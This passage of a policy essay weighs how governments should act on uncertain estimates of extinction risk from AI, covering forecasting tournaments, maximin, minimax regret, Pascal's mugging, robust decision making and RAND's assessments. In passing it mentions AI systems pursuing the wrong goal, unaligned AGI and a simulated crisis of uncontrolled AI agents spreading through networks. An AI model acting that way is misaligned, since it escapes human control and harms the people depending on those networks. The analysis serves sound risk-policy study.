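So about 100,000 questions are enough with either score. This number is approximate, because only about 1,000 of those questions have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those 1,000 events happen. But it is at least a thousand times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score, and about ten million times smaller than their figure for the Brier score.

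A better-designed test would need far fewer questions. All the information comes from the 1,000 questions about rare events, so an organizer could ask only those. And suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if her forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that (0.99^300).

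Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion mostly holds. Nobody answers 100,000 questions, and the tournament had 172. An organizer could perhaps ask about a thousand rare events, such as dam failures or freak weather, but a forecaster who did well on those might still be poor at judging AI. The obstacle is the lack of a reference class, and the arithmetic of scoring matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

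They also claim that scoring severely penalizes the opposite mistake, because under the logarithmic score a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens can never recover. But that penalty applies only if the event happens. If a forecaster gives one in a million to each of 300 events that actually have a 0.1% chance, there is a 74% chance that none of them happens and her record looks perfect. A short record can't reveal her mistake or G's.

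### Too high or too low

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably inflated. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to join the safety community, where a high estimate can signal commitment. Forecasting as a hobby also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup, which supports part of this argument.

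The wording of a question also affects the estimates. When FRI surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee guessed that the tournament's participants would be much less sensitive to this, because they had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody really knows how to elicit very low probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

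One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments for inflation doesn't work. They say that since scoring punishes underestimates so heavily, an unsure forecaster will rationally report the higher end of her range. In a footnote they correct this to the mean of her range, and add that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call her true belief. Suppose she is 90% confident that the risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her median is 0.01%, but her mean is

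0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%.

Ord and colleagues used this calculation for colliders. Her probability of extinction really is about 1%, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated it.

Other biases push the forecasts in the opposite direction. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where expecting little change is usually right, and that habit led them to underestimate AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who did rely on the forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists. The results of 2025 weaken that advice. Nobody has measured the biases on either side for this question, so we can't say whether they leave the typical estimate too high or too low.

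### Who has to justify what

If the numbers are unreliable, they can't establish that the risk is either high or low. A reader raised this objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast about something unprecedented. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from an optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%, but they don't say which reference class or theory that limit comes from.

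They answer this in another footnote. They grant that forecasters may underestimate the risk, but they leave those reasons aside because the people asking for restrictions rely on high estimates. Anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the request, including against the charge that it is inflated. They would want to examine low estimates just as closely if someone used them to argue for restrictions.

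This is a reasonable rule for governments, and it explains why they may demand more from one side. It can support the claim that a restriction hasn't been justified, but it doesn't help anyone judge how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor can't conclude that the estimates are too high after setting aside the reasons they might be too low.

The burden of proof also doesn't always fall on the person who wants a restriction. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Tokson objects that if the state could never act on beliefs that reasonable people reject, a large share of existing law would be invalid. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics using rough scientific estimates, and he sees no reason for them to wait until the danger from AI is "quantified to the last decimal place". He would choose the policy whose worst outcome is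 least bad, though that rule has its own difficulties.

But Tokson overstates the support for his side. He writes that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. That may hold for the survey he cites, but the median AI expert in the tournament gave 3%. He also describes his opponents as wanting governments to ignore the danger, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject doing nothing.

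The more a policy burdens people, the stronger its justification should be, and the two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor say that explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. A rule that developers must report serious accidents burdens no one much, so a government can defend it with a plausible story about how AI might do harm. The government would need a much stronger justification for a ban on training larger models.

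### Whether to state a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to drop the "charade of quantification". They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Khan's 15% as evidence that people can't be trusted to read the numbers correctly. They also warn that officials who multiply a small probability by an enormous loss can end up justifying almost anything, as in Pascal's wager.

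A former FRI employee who had moved to the forecasting site Metaculus replied that words are worse than numbers. Readers attach very different probabilities to phrases such as "very unlikely", and Narayanan and Kapoor use "negligible" without defining it. Numbers also help people find out where they disagree, which they can't do if one says "negligible" and the other says "serious". Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Each can estimate how likely a large AI-enabled cyberattack on the power grid is, and how likely extinction would be after one. They can then compare their answers.

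The reply also gives an example of a forecast that was useful because it changed. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers and officials contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters could watch troop movements and learned the answer within weeks. A rise from 3% to 6% in the estimated chance of extinction from AI may only show that the forecasters have become more anxious.

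Karger makes a more modest case for the numbers. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is big enough to matter, usually without saying how big, and that the tournament gives them explicit numbers to start from and disagree with. He accepts that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" and easier to rely on an analyst who explains how something might happen. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for similar explanations. They praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons, and object more strongly to surveys that publish only a median.

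### Policies for a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments instead to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and to get better at responding to new evidence. They think forecasts can help with this if they concern milestones, such as AI's effects on employment, where forecasters can build a track record. But the milestones have to be meaningful. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

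Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that policies should be "helpful even if the risk is negligible" is stricter than it sounds. It would rule out fire insurance, because the premium is wasted on a house that has a negligible chance of burning. A government that followed the rule would take only the precautions that are worthwhile anyway, such as better computer security, and it would do the same if it knew that the risk was close to zero. The rule therefore doesn't avoid choosing an estimate of the risk. Uncertainty also raises the question of whether policies should be helpful if the risk is high.

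A government can use a range in a less one-sided way by asking how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a given policy to be worth its cost. If the policy would remove a fraction *r* of the risk, this break-even probability is

*p* = cost/(*r* × harm).

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy costs $100 billion, it is worth adopting when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. The tournament's median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, so someone who accepted either would support the policy. If it costs $500 billion, the break-even probability is 5%, and the policy is worth adopting on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. At $2 trillion, the break-even probability is 20%, which is above both medians. Officials would still have to estimate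 how well the policy works and whether it does harm of its own, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that some restrictions would do a great deal of harm.

A year later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor filled in some of what their earlier essay left open. They recommend resilience (measures that help society withstand harm whatever form it takes) and policies that produce better evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They argue against keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems that might fail. This argument for some policies doesn't rely on a probability of extinction, but it does rely on their expectation that AI will spread slowly enough for people to notice and fix problems. FRI's worried participants would dispute that assumption first, since they expected AI to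 overtake humans as the main force in the world by 2045.

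## The proposal to guard against the worst case

Tokson's rule for AI policy is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities, so it appeals to people who think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that nobody has a reliable probability of extinction from AI. Cowen took ignorance as a reason to worry less about AI, whereas someone who applies maximin takes it as a reason to worry more, and gives a danger with unknown odds more weight than one whose odds are known to be small.

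### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows how badly maximin can go wrong. One option yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a second option yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the first scenario had a 99% chance, the second option would average 14.9 and the first only 6.99.

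The political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Sunstein sets out Rawls's three conditions: the chooser can't assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them; she cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees; and the options she rejects could have results she could hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three hold to the highest degree.

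The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He imagines a choice between A, where you get either $100 or shot, and B, where you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B seems the obvious choice, because you would hardly risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would call for precautions.

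People could certainly hardly accept extinction, but AGI doesn't clearly meet the other conditions. The tournament's forecasts ranged from almost zero to more than 10%, and people disagree about whether such a range amounts to having no probability estimate at all. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone dying of a disease that AI might cure cares a great deal about what she would lose in a long pause. A modest precaution, such as testing a model before its release, comes closer because it gives up much less.

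Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that Gardiner's requirement of realism reintroduces probabilities. A 0.01% chance of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable even though a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping is not, and an official who has to draw such lines might as well use the numbers to compare costs and benefits. The philosopher David Resnik would instead ask whether there are scientific arguments for the threat, such as precedents or a coherent explanation of how it would happen. Officials can use that test to choose which threats to examine, but a threat can pass it and still be almost impossible, so they also need to know roughly how likely it is to decide how much to spend.

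### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which people seem to give unknown odds extra weight. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed mix. A player wins $100 if she draws the colour she bet on. Many people prefer the first urn whether they bet on red or black.

No single probability explains both preferences. If she prefers the first urn for red, she is acting as if the chance of red in the second urn is below 50%. The chance of black there must then be above 50%, so she should prefer the second urn for black. Economists call her preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

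Many people choose this way, but that doesn't make it rational. Suppose a player will pay $45 for a ticket on either colour from the first urn, but only $40 for one from the second. If she buys a red ticket and a black ticket on the same draw from the first urn, she pays $90 and is certain to collect $100. The same pair from the second urn also guarantees $100 but costs $80, so she is paying $10 more for the same return. She could also choose her colour by tossing a coin, which gives her a 50% chance of winning from the second urn whatever its mix of colours.

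Her caution can be defended because people seldom hold both tickets, and whoever filled the second urn may have wanted her to lose. Sunstein says that formal work is inconclusive and hasn't ruled out maximin. But even if it is rational to avoid unknown odds, a pause in AI development also has unknown odds, so ambiguity aversion alone doesn't favour a pause.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) concludes that risk avoidance is a better basis than ambiguity aversion for the precautionary principle. A risk-avoidant person gives bad outcomes extra weight even when she knows the odds. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, has a formula for this. If an option has two possible outcomes and the better one has probability *p*, its value is

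value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

For someone who cares only about averages, *r*(*p*) is *p*. A cautious person might use *p*² instead. Suppose music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10, law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and failure is worth nothing. On average, music school is slightly better (1 against 0.99). With *p*², music school is worth 0.1 and law school 0.98.

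Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable when people choose for themselves. But when they choose for others whose attitudes they don't know, such as future generations, she thinks they should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Under her rule, unlike maximin, a large enough benefit can still outweigh a bad outcome.

### What maximin gives up

Sunstein considers several objections to maximin, including that it is trivial under Rawls's conditions. If people could remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for $1, they should pay it, and they hardly need a theory to reach that conclusion. Most disputed precautions cost far more. Sunstein writes that we might have to stay at home today, tomorrow and the day after to eliminate the worst case for every pandemic. If precaution requires large sacrifices, Rawls's condition about gains fails, and anyone who still wants to use maximin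 needs a different argument for it.

Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. In an example from Phillips-Robins, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a problem that would harm millions of patients. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug. Sunstein answers that the objection relies on a known probability, whereas maximin is meant for cases without one. He accepts that the objection may succeed when people know that the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

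That reply limits maximin to cases close to pure uncertainty. Sunstein himself thinks these are rare in regulation, though he adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. AGI may be one, since forecasters haven't agreed on a range. But many of them do give ranges, and anyone who accepts one can't defend maximin by claiming to know nothing about the odds.

Maximin also ignores the best outcomes, which Sunstein says "may promise miracles". Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, with unknown odds. A regulator following maximin would ban it. A regulator following the opposite rule, maximax, would allow it, because maximax picks the option with the best possible outcome. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, call the two rules "equally rational" when nobody knows the odds. Sunstein thinks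 people can do better than choose between them arbitrarily, because they often know roughly how good or bad each outcome would be, and here a $10 million loss is minor compared with the possible gain.

Following the rule can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown odds, and the same number of lesser disasters with known odds, some as high as 90%. Under maximin, the society must spend heavily to guard against each possible catastrophe. After paying to guard against even one, it may have nothing left for a lesser disaster that is very likely to happen.

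Precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. Phillips-Robins points out that AI might find cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity, and that research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it. A pause in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere build AGI first. If every available policy could end in extinction, their worst cases are equally bad, so maximin can't rank the policies.

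Sunstein ends up supporting maximin when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. He also writes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting would be imprudent, and that if we take too many precautions, "so be it". That last claim is hard to accept given his own warnings about lost benefits, unless the extra precautions sacrifice fairly little.

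### A worked example

Suppose AI will turn out to be either benign or dangerous, and a government must choose between full speed, safeguards and a pause before it knows which. The payoffs below are invented. A policy's regret is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff any of the three policies could have achieved in the same case.

| Policy | If AI is benign | If AI is dangerous | Greatest regret |
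|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −1,000 | 950 |
| Safeguards | 90 | −100 | 50 |
| Pause | 20 | −50 | 80 |

Maximin picks the pause because its worst result, −50, is the best of the three worst results. Another rule, minimax regret, looks at how far each policy could fall short of the best policy in each case, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The pause would fall short by 80 points if AI is benign, while safeguards would fall short by at most 50, so this rule picks safeguards.

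People disagree about which of these rules is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Someone following minimax regret would add the chemical, while someone following maximin would not, because adding it could lead to the worst result, both a dead lake and poisoned animals. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding that result. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

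Minimax regret has an odd defect, because adding an option that it rejects can reverse its ranking of two others that haven't changed. Suppose the government also considers a permanent ban, with a value of −30 if AI is benign and 0 if it is dangerous. The ban's greatest regret is 130, so the rule rejects it. But because the ban would do so well if AI is dangerous, adding it raises the greatest regret of safeguards to 100. The pause's greatest regret is still 80, so the rule now ranks the pause above safeguards.

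Now let *q* be the chance that AI is dangerous. The average payoffs are

full speed: 100 − 1,100*q*
safeguards: 90 − 190*q*
pause: 20 − 70*q*.

Break-even analysis also works for comparing three policies. Safeguards are better than full speed when *q* is above 10/910, or about 1.1%. A pause is better than safeguards only when *q* is above 70/120, or about 58%. A government that thinks the chance is between 2% and 50% can therefore require safeguards without settling on a number.

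Sunstein also uses break-even analysis when benefits are uncertain. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even if nobody knows where in that range they lie. The method fails when the range includes the break-even point. If officials know only that a technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, they can't use break-even analysis to decide whether to allow it.

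Someone who puts *q* between 0.1% and 10% has this problem when choosing between full speed and safeguards, but she can still compare the two possible mistakes. If *q* is 0.1%, requiring safeguards loses about 9 points on average. If *q* is 10%, going at full speed loses 81. Buchak's formula with *p*² is more cautious and lowers the two break-even points to about 0.55% and 35%, but unlike maximin, it doesn't recommend a pause at low probabilities.

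All of this depends on the payoffs. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change | Safeguards beat full speed above | Pause beats safeguards above | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 58% | Pause | Safeguards |
| Safeguards pay 60 if AI is benign, not 90 | 4.3% | 44% | Pause | Safeguards |
| Pause pays 80 if AI is benign, not 20 | 1.1% | 17% | Pause | Pause |
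| Pause pays −200 if AI is dangerous, not −50 | 1.1% | Never | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Full speed pays −10,000 if AI is dangerous, not −1,000 | 0.1% | 58% | Pause | Safeguards |

Two people who both put the chance of danger at 20% would disagree about a pause if one valued its outcome at 20 when AI is benign and the other valued it at 80. In the last row, the disaster under full speed is ten times worse. That strengthens the case for safeguards over full speed, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a pause over safeguards unless safeguards might also fail to prevent the larger disaster.

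A government might also wait and learn more. If *q* is 10%, safeguards score 71 points on average. A perfect test for danger would let the government choose between full speed and a pause based on the result, for an average of 85, so the test would be worth a delay that lowered the score by up to 14 points. Sunstein notes that US guidance in effect until 2023 let agencies consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs too. Officials who want to wait because they lack data may be unable to calculate those costs for the same reason.

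### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that if God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, so even a small chance that he exists makes belief the better bet. In a modern variant called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. If you think he is too unlikely to be telling the truth, he can promise to save more. Phillips-Robins describes a similar trap for governments, in which the mere suggestion that an action could cause extinction would stop it.

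It is hard to say where this reasoning goes wrong. A policy with a 99% chance of saving ten million lives seems better than one certain to save a million. A third policy, with 99% of the second's chance of success, seems better still if it would save ten times as many people when it works. After about 1,375 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Anyone who rejects the last policy has to say which step was a mistake, or accept that a series of improvements can lead to a worse policy.

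The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy. Scientists gave a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2 to 5 degrees, which leaves about 5% for anything hotter. Nobody knows how quickly the probabilities fall beyond 5 degrees. If they fall quickly, there is little chance of more than 6 degrees, but if they fall slowly, there is more than a 1% chance of more than 10. Under certain assumptions, a slow decline makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention.

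One response is to cap the loss used in the calculation. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, estimated that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that figure, a one in a billion chance of extinction justifies spending only $600,000 to remove it. But other estimates are far higher, and Phillips-Robins warns that the answer depends heavily on where one sets the cap.

Another reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. A claim that a policy will save ten lives is plausible, while a claim that it will save billions suggests that something went wrong in the calculation. If the chance that a promise to save *N* lives is true falls in proportion to 1/*N*², the expected number of lives saved is proportional to

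*N* × 1/*N*² = 1/*N*,

so the mugger makes his offer worse by raising it. This doesn't apply in the same way to extinction, because everyone already agrees that about eight billion people are alive to lose.

Some possibilities are too arbitrary to act on, however large the stakes. For example, a god might reward belief or might reward honest doubt. If a person has no more reason to expect one than the other, the two possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues reasoned the same way about whether dropping a pencil could end the world.

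AGI is a poor fit for Pascal's mugging on most published estimates. The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, and homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that. The possibility isn't arbitrary either, since companies are trying to build AGI and engineers have already seen AI systems pursue the wrong goal. People can also give reasons to think AGI might prevent other catastrophes, and weigh those reasons against the danger. But someone who thinks the chance is one in a trillion, and supports a ban only because trillions of future people might never be born, is reasoning much like someone who pays the mugger.

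Contributing to a small effort can look like giving in to a Pascal's mugging even when the risk is large. If a thousand research projects together lower the risk of extinction from 3% to 2%, each lowers it by only one in 100,000 on average. It makes more sense to judge the whole programme, just as a city judges its fire brigade rather than each hydrant. But this still requires evidence that the programme would lower the risk at all.

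There is no agreed probability below which people may ignore a danger. Phillips-Robins doesn't want US agencies to dismiss a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. When a calculation relies on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, he wants agencies to also explain in words why the policy makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly demand explanations from forecasters.

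### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for problems with deep uncertainty. Planners use it to find a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of a city planning a flood wall, which would test several designs against a wide range of futures. The city might then come up with a new design, or revise the futures to show the differences between designs more clearly, and repeat the test.

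Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a study from 2000 in which Lempert and David Robalino compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together. Lempert and Robalino built a computer model of many different energy users whose choices affect the economy and, later, one another. They knew some of its inputs well, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide in the air, but had only ranges for others, such as the effect of energy prices on growth. A search program selected 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the possible futures.

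Robalino and Lempert then found the five inputs that mattered most to the choice, varied those while holding the others at their averages, and measured each policy's regret. They found that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if users have different preferences and either the technology improves with scale or users learn about it by trying it. They also used a form of break-even analysis to work out how likely severe climate damage and such an economy would have to be for the combined policy to be the better choice. The last step in the method is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails and, if there are any, to change the policy or the set of futures.

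Mogensen and Thorstad ask why the method looks for policies that are good enough rather than the one that is best in the most futures. They compare the choice to an election. Suppose 40% of voters want only a carbon tax and 60% want a tax with subsidies. If the ballot offers two versions of the tax with subsidies, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax without subsidies wins with 40%. If people can vote for every policy they find acceptable, the majority doesn't split. Similarly, a policy shouldn't lose just because an analyst added a similar one to the list.

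The choice of which futures to list is a more serious problem. In the worked example, suppose a policy does tolerably well if it comes within 60 points of the best result. Safeguards pass whether AI is benign or dangerous, so it doesn't matter how many futures of each kind an analyst includes. If the limit is 20 points, full speed and safeguards pass only when AI is benign, and the pause passes only when it is dangerous. An analyst who lists ten benign futures and two dangerous ones will then reject the pause, but reversing those numbers would lead the analyst to choose it, without any new evidence about AI.

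Mogensen and Thorstad argue that choosing the policy that passes in the most futures seems to treat each future as equally likely, although the method is meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Alexander found the same difficulty in counting Cowen's scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad think analysts might answer the objection by comparing sets of probabilities instead of futures, because a person with imprecise beliefs needn't think that exactly one set is correct. They find the objection harder to escape when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

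The method is most useful when it finds a policy that does acceptably well in almost every future tested, or a specific weakness that people can fix. Mogensen and Thorstad also note that the method is too new for anyone to know whether it leads to better results over many decades. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) wants experts to use several models and to work out policies together with decision-makers and the public. Involving more people makes it harder for one analyst to leave out an inconvenient future, but the whole group may still miss a way AGI could go wrong.

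## How governments and developers have acted without an agreed probability

### The assessment Congress ordered

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now part of the U.S. Code. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to "coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk" that looks 30 years ahead and covers AI, asteroids and comets, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and supervolcanoes. The department gave the work to RAND, where Lempert was one of the researchers, and published the result in October 2024.

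The act doesn't say how likely a disaster has to be to count as a risk. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes its definition of existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which could cover a chance of one in ten or one in a trillion. An earlier bill would have had a committee determine "the likely occurrence of each kind of risk", according to U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*. The final act called for estimates of likelihood only where these were reasonably feasible and credible. Willis and colleagues gave no likelihood estimates of their own for AI.

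Willis and colleagues reviewed studies published between January 2013 and September 2023, and asked the same questions about each hazard, including what causes it, how much harm it could do and how good the evidence is. They didn't build the assessment around probabilities, partly because the evidence on several hazards is too thin. AI is new, the last supereruption was 26,000 years ago, and scientists poorly understand some of the processes that could change the climate abruptly. Asking experts for numbers wouldn't solve this, and Willis and colleagues say they would have low confidence in an estimate from any source. They also think that ranking such different hazards by a single number would hide more than it revealed. They prefer "storylines", which describe how a disaster would unfold, because an analyst can see which steps are well understood and where somebody could intervene.

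They still give figures where they can. They put the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.2% over the 30 years. For nuclear war this century, they report published estimates ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling on AI catastrophe, and call its likelihood "deeply uncertain". They mention surveys in which the median AI researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in 2016 and 2022, and 2% in 2019, but treat these as a record of opinion.

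The probability is hard to estimate partly because AI might cause a catastrophe by making an older danger worse. A faulty AI warning system could convince a president that missiles were coming. Researchers have already used a drug-discovery model to propose new chemical weapons, though one of the researchers pointed out that someone would still have to make the molecules. Even someone who understood AI perfectly couldn't say how likely it is to help start a nuclear war, because nobody knows how likely nuclear war is.

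In a footnote, Willis and colleagues warn that "low confidence is not a proxy for low probability", which is also Alexander's objection to Cowen. They follow their own warning less closely when they discuss an AI takeover. They call its likelihood over 100 years unknowable, but say they see "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30 years. A hurried official could take this to mean that the chance is low. But when there is little evidence of any kind, compelling evidence would probably be missing whether the chance was 0.1% or 10%.

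They are right to ask people who fear a takeover what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe. The answers they found were thought experiments. Anyone whose estimate of the risk relies on such thought experiments has some reason to lower it, but not to any particular figure.

### Plans for some hazards, research for others

Willis and colleagues chart the hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. Small asteroids and the local effects of volcanoes would do regional harm and are well understood, so the researchers advise governments to write response plans and test them. Unaligned AGI, whose goals would conflict with ours, would do more widespread harm and is poorly understood. For hazards like that, they recommend research, international talks, and exercises that test a strategy against many possible futures.

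Willis and colleagues also list ways to reduce each risk. For supervolcanoes, these even include untested ideas such as tents in the stratosphere to catch what the volcano throws out. For AI, they mark response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what path a catastrophe would take. That seems too strict, since food stocks, backup communications and plans for keeping a government running would be useful after many kinds of disaster, and they themselves recommend measures that help with several hazards.

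Planning only where the evidence is good can leave the least understood hazard with the least preparation, even when nobody thinks it is the least likely. Suppose two hazards would do equal harm and each has a 2% chance of striking this decade. The first estimate comes from a long record of past events, and the second is the average of guesses between zero and 10%. The expected losses are the same, but a government that plans this way would build shelters against the first hazard and commission studies of the second.

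The studies have some merit, since research is worth more when its results could change a decision, and a detailed plan for the wrong disaster wastes money. But studies don't protect anyone if the disaster comes before they are finished. Willis and colleagues warn against looking for solutions only where it is easiest to look, and they want planners to test strategies even against uncertainties that research can't resolve. So they don't tell governments to ignore AI. The danger is that officials will follow only the easier half of this advice, by funding some research and waiting.

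### Preparing for scenarios

By 2026 other researchers at RAND were giving advice closer to military planning. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners argue about how likely such events are but plan for them without waiting to agree. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to plan for the early arrival of AGI in the same way.

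Planners still need a rough sense of probability to decide which scenarios are plausible, just as applying Gardiner's principle requires deciding which threats are "realistic". But preparing a scenario is a small step compared with pausing AI development, so including a few very unlikely scenarios matters less.

RAND ran a simulated crisis in which participants advised the US President after a large cyberattack. A simulated week later, they learned that investigators blamed uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computer networks for no known reason, and had to advise the President again. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) draw on similar exercises about AI and biological threats. They propose that the government improve its early detection of outbreaks, monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities more closely, and prepare playbooks. These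 exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, but they can show whether participants know who has the authority to disconnect a network. If nobody knows, officials can fix that however likely a crisis is.

Members of Congress have looked for similar measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting in January with Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and outside experts to discuss warning signs of more autonomous AI and "no-regrets" actions the government could take. Such actions are easy to agree on because they would be worth taking whatever happens. For the same reason, a government that takes only these actions is doing roughly what it would do if it thought the risk was negligible, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's rule.

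In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should try to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many options open as it can. They favor this over organizing policy around winning a race to AGI or slowing it down. Their approach means making AI systems harder to disrupt and being able to counter an adversary whose AI-enabled weapons are improving quickly.

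### Acting early, acting late and waiting for a trigger

Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing facilities, but it could have used them anyway. This comparison seems to clearly favor preparing early.

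But some early measures have much greater drawbacks. Rules can burden small companies more than large ones, make it harder to publish models openly, and hold back AI tools that defend computer networks. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can use the comparison to justify almost any spending, because they can always point to a worse catastrophe. Sunstein's society faces the same problem when it spends its whole budget on the first of a thousand possible catastrophes.

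They therefore separate investments that are useful on any timeline, such as government expertise in testing AI, from policies that make sense only on some timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI may come soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it won't. An official who chooses either policy is betting on when AGI will arrive, and should say so and name the evidence that would change her mind.

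Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers: AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should revisit any policy that assumed AGI was a long way off. For security, the trigger should be what a model can do rather than how many people use it, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. For employment policy, officials can watch wages and layoffs.

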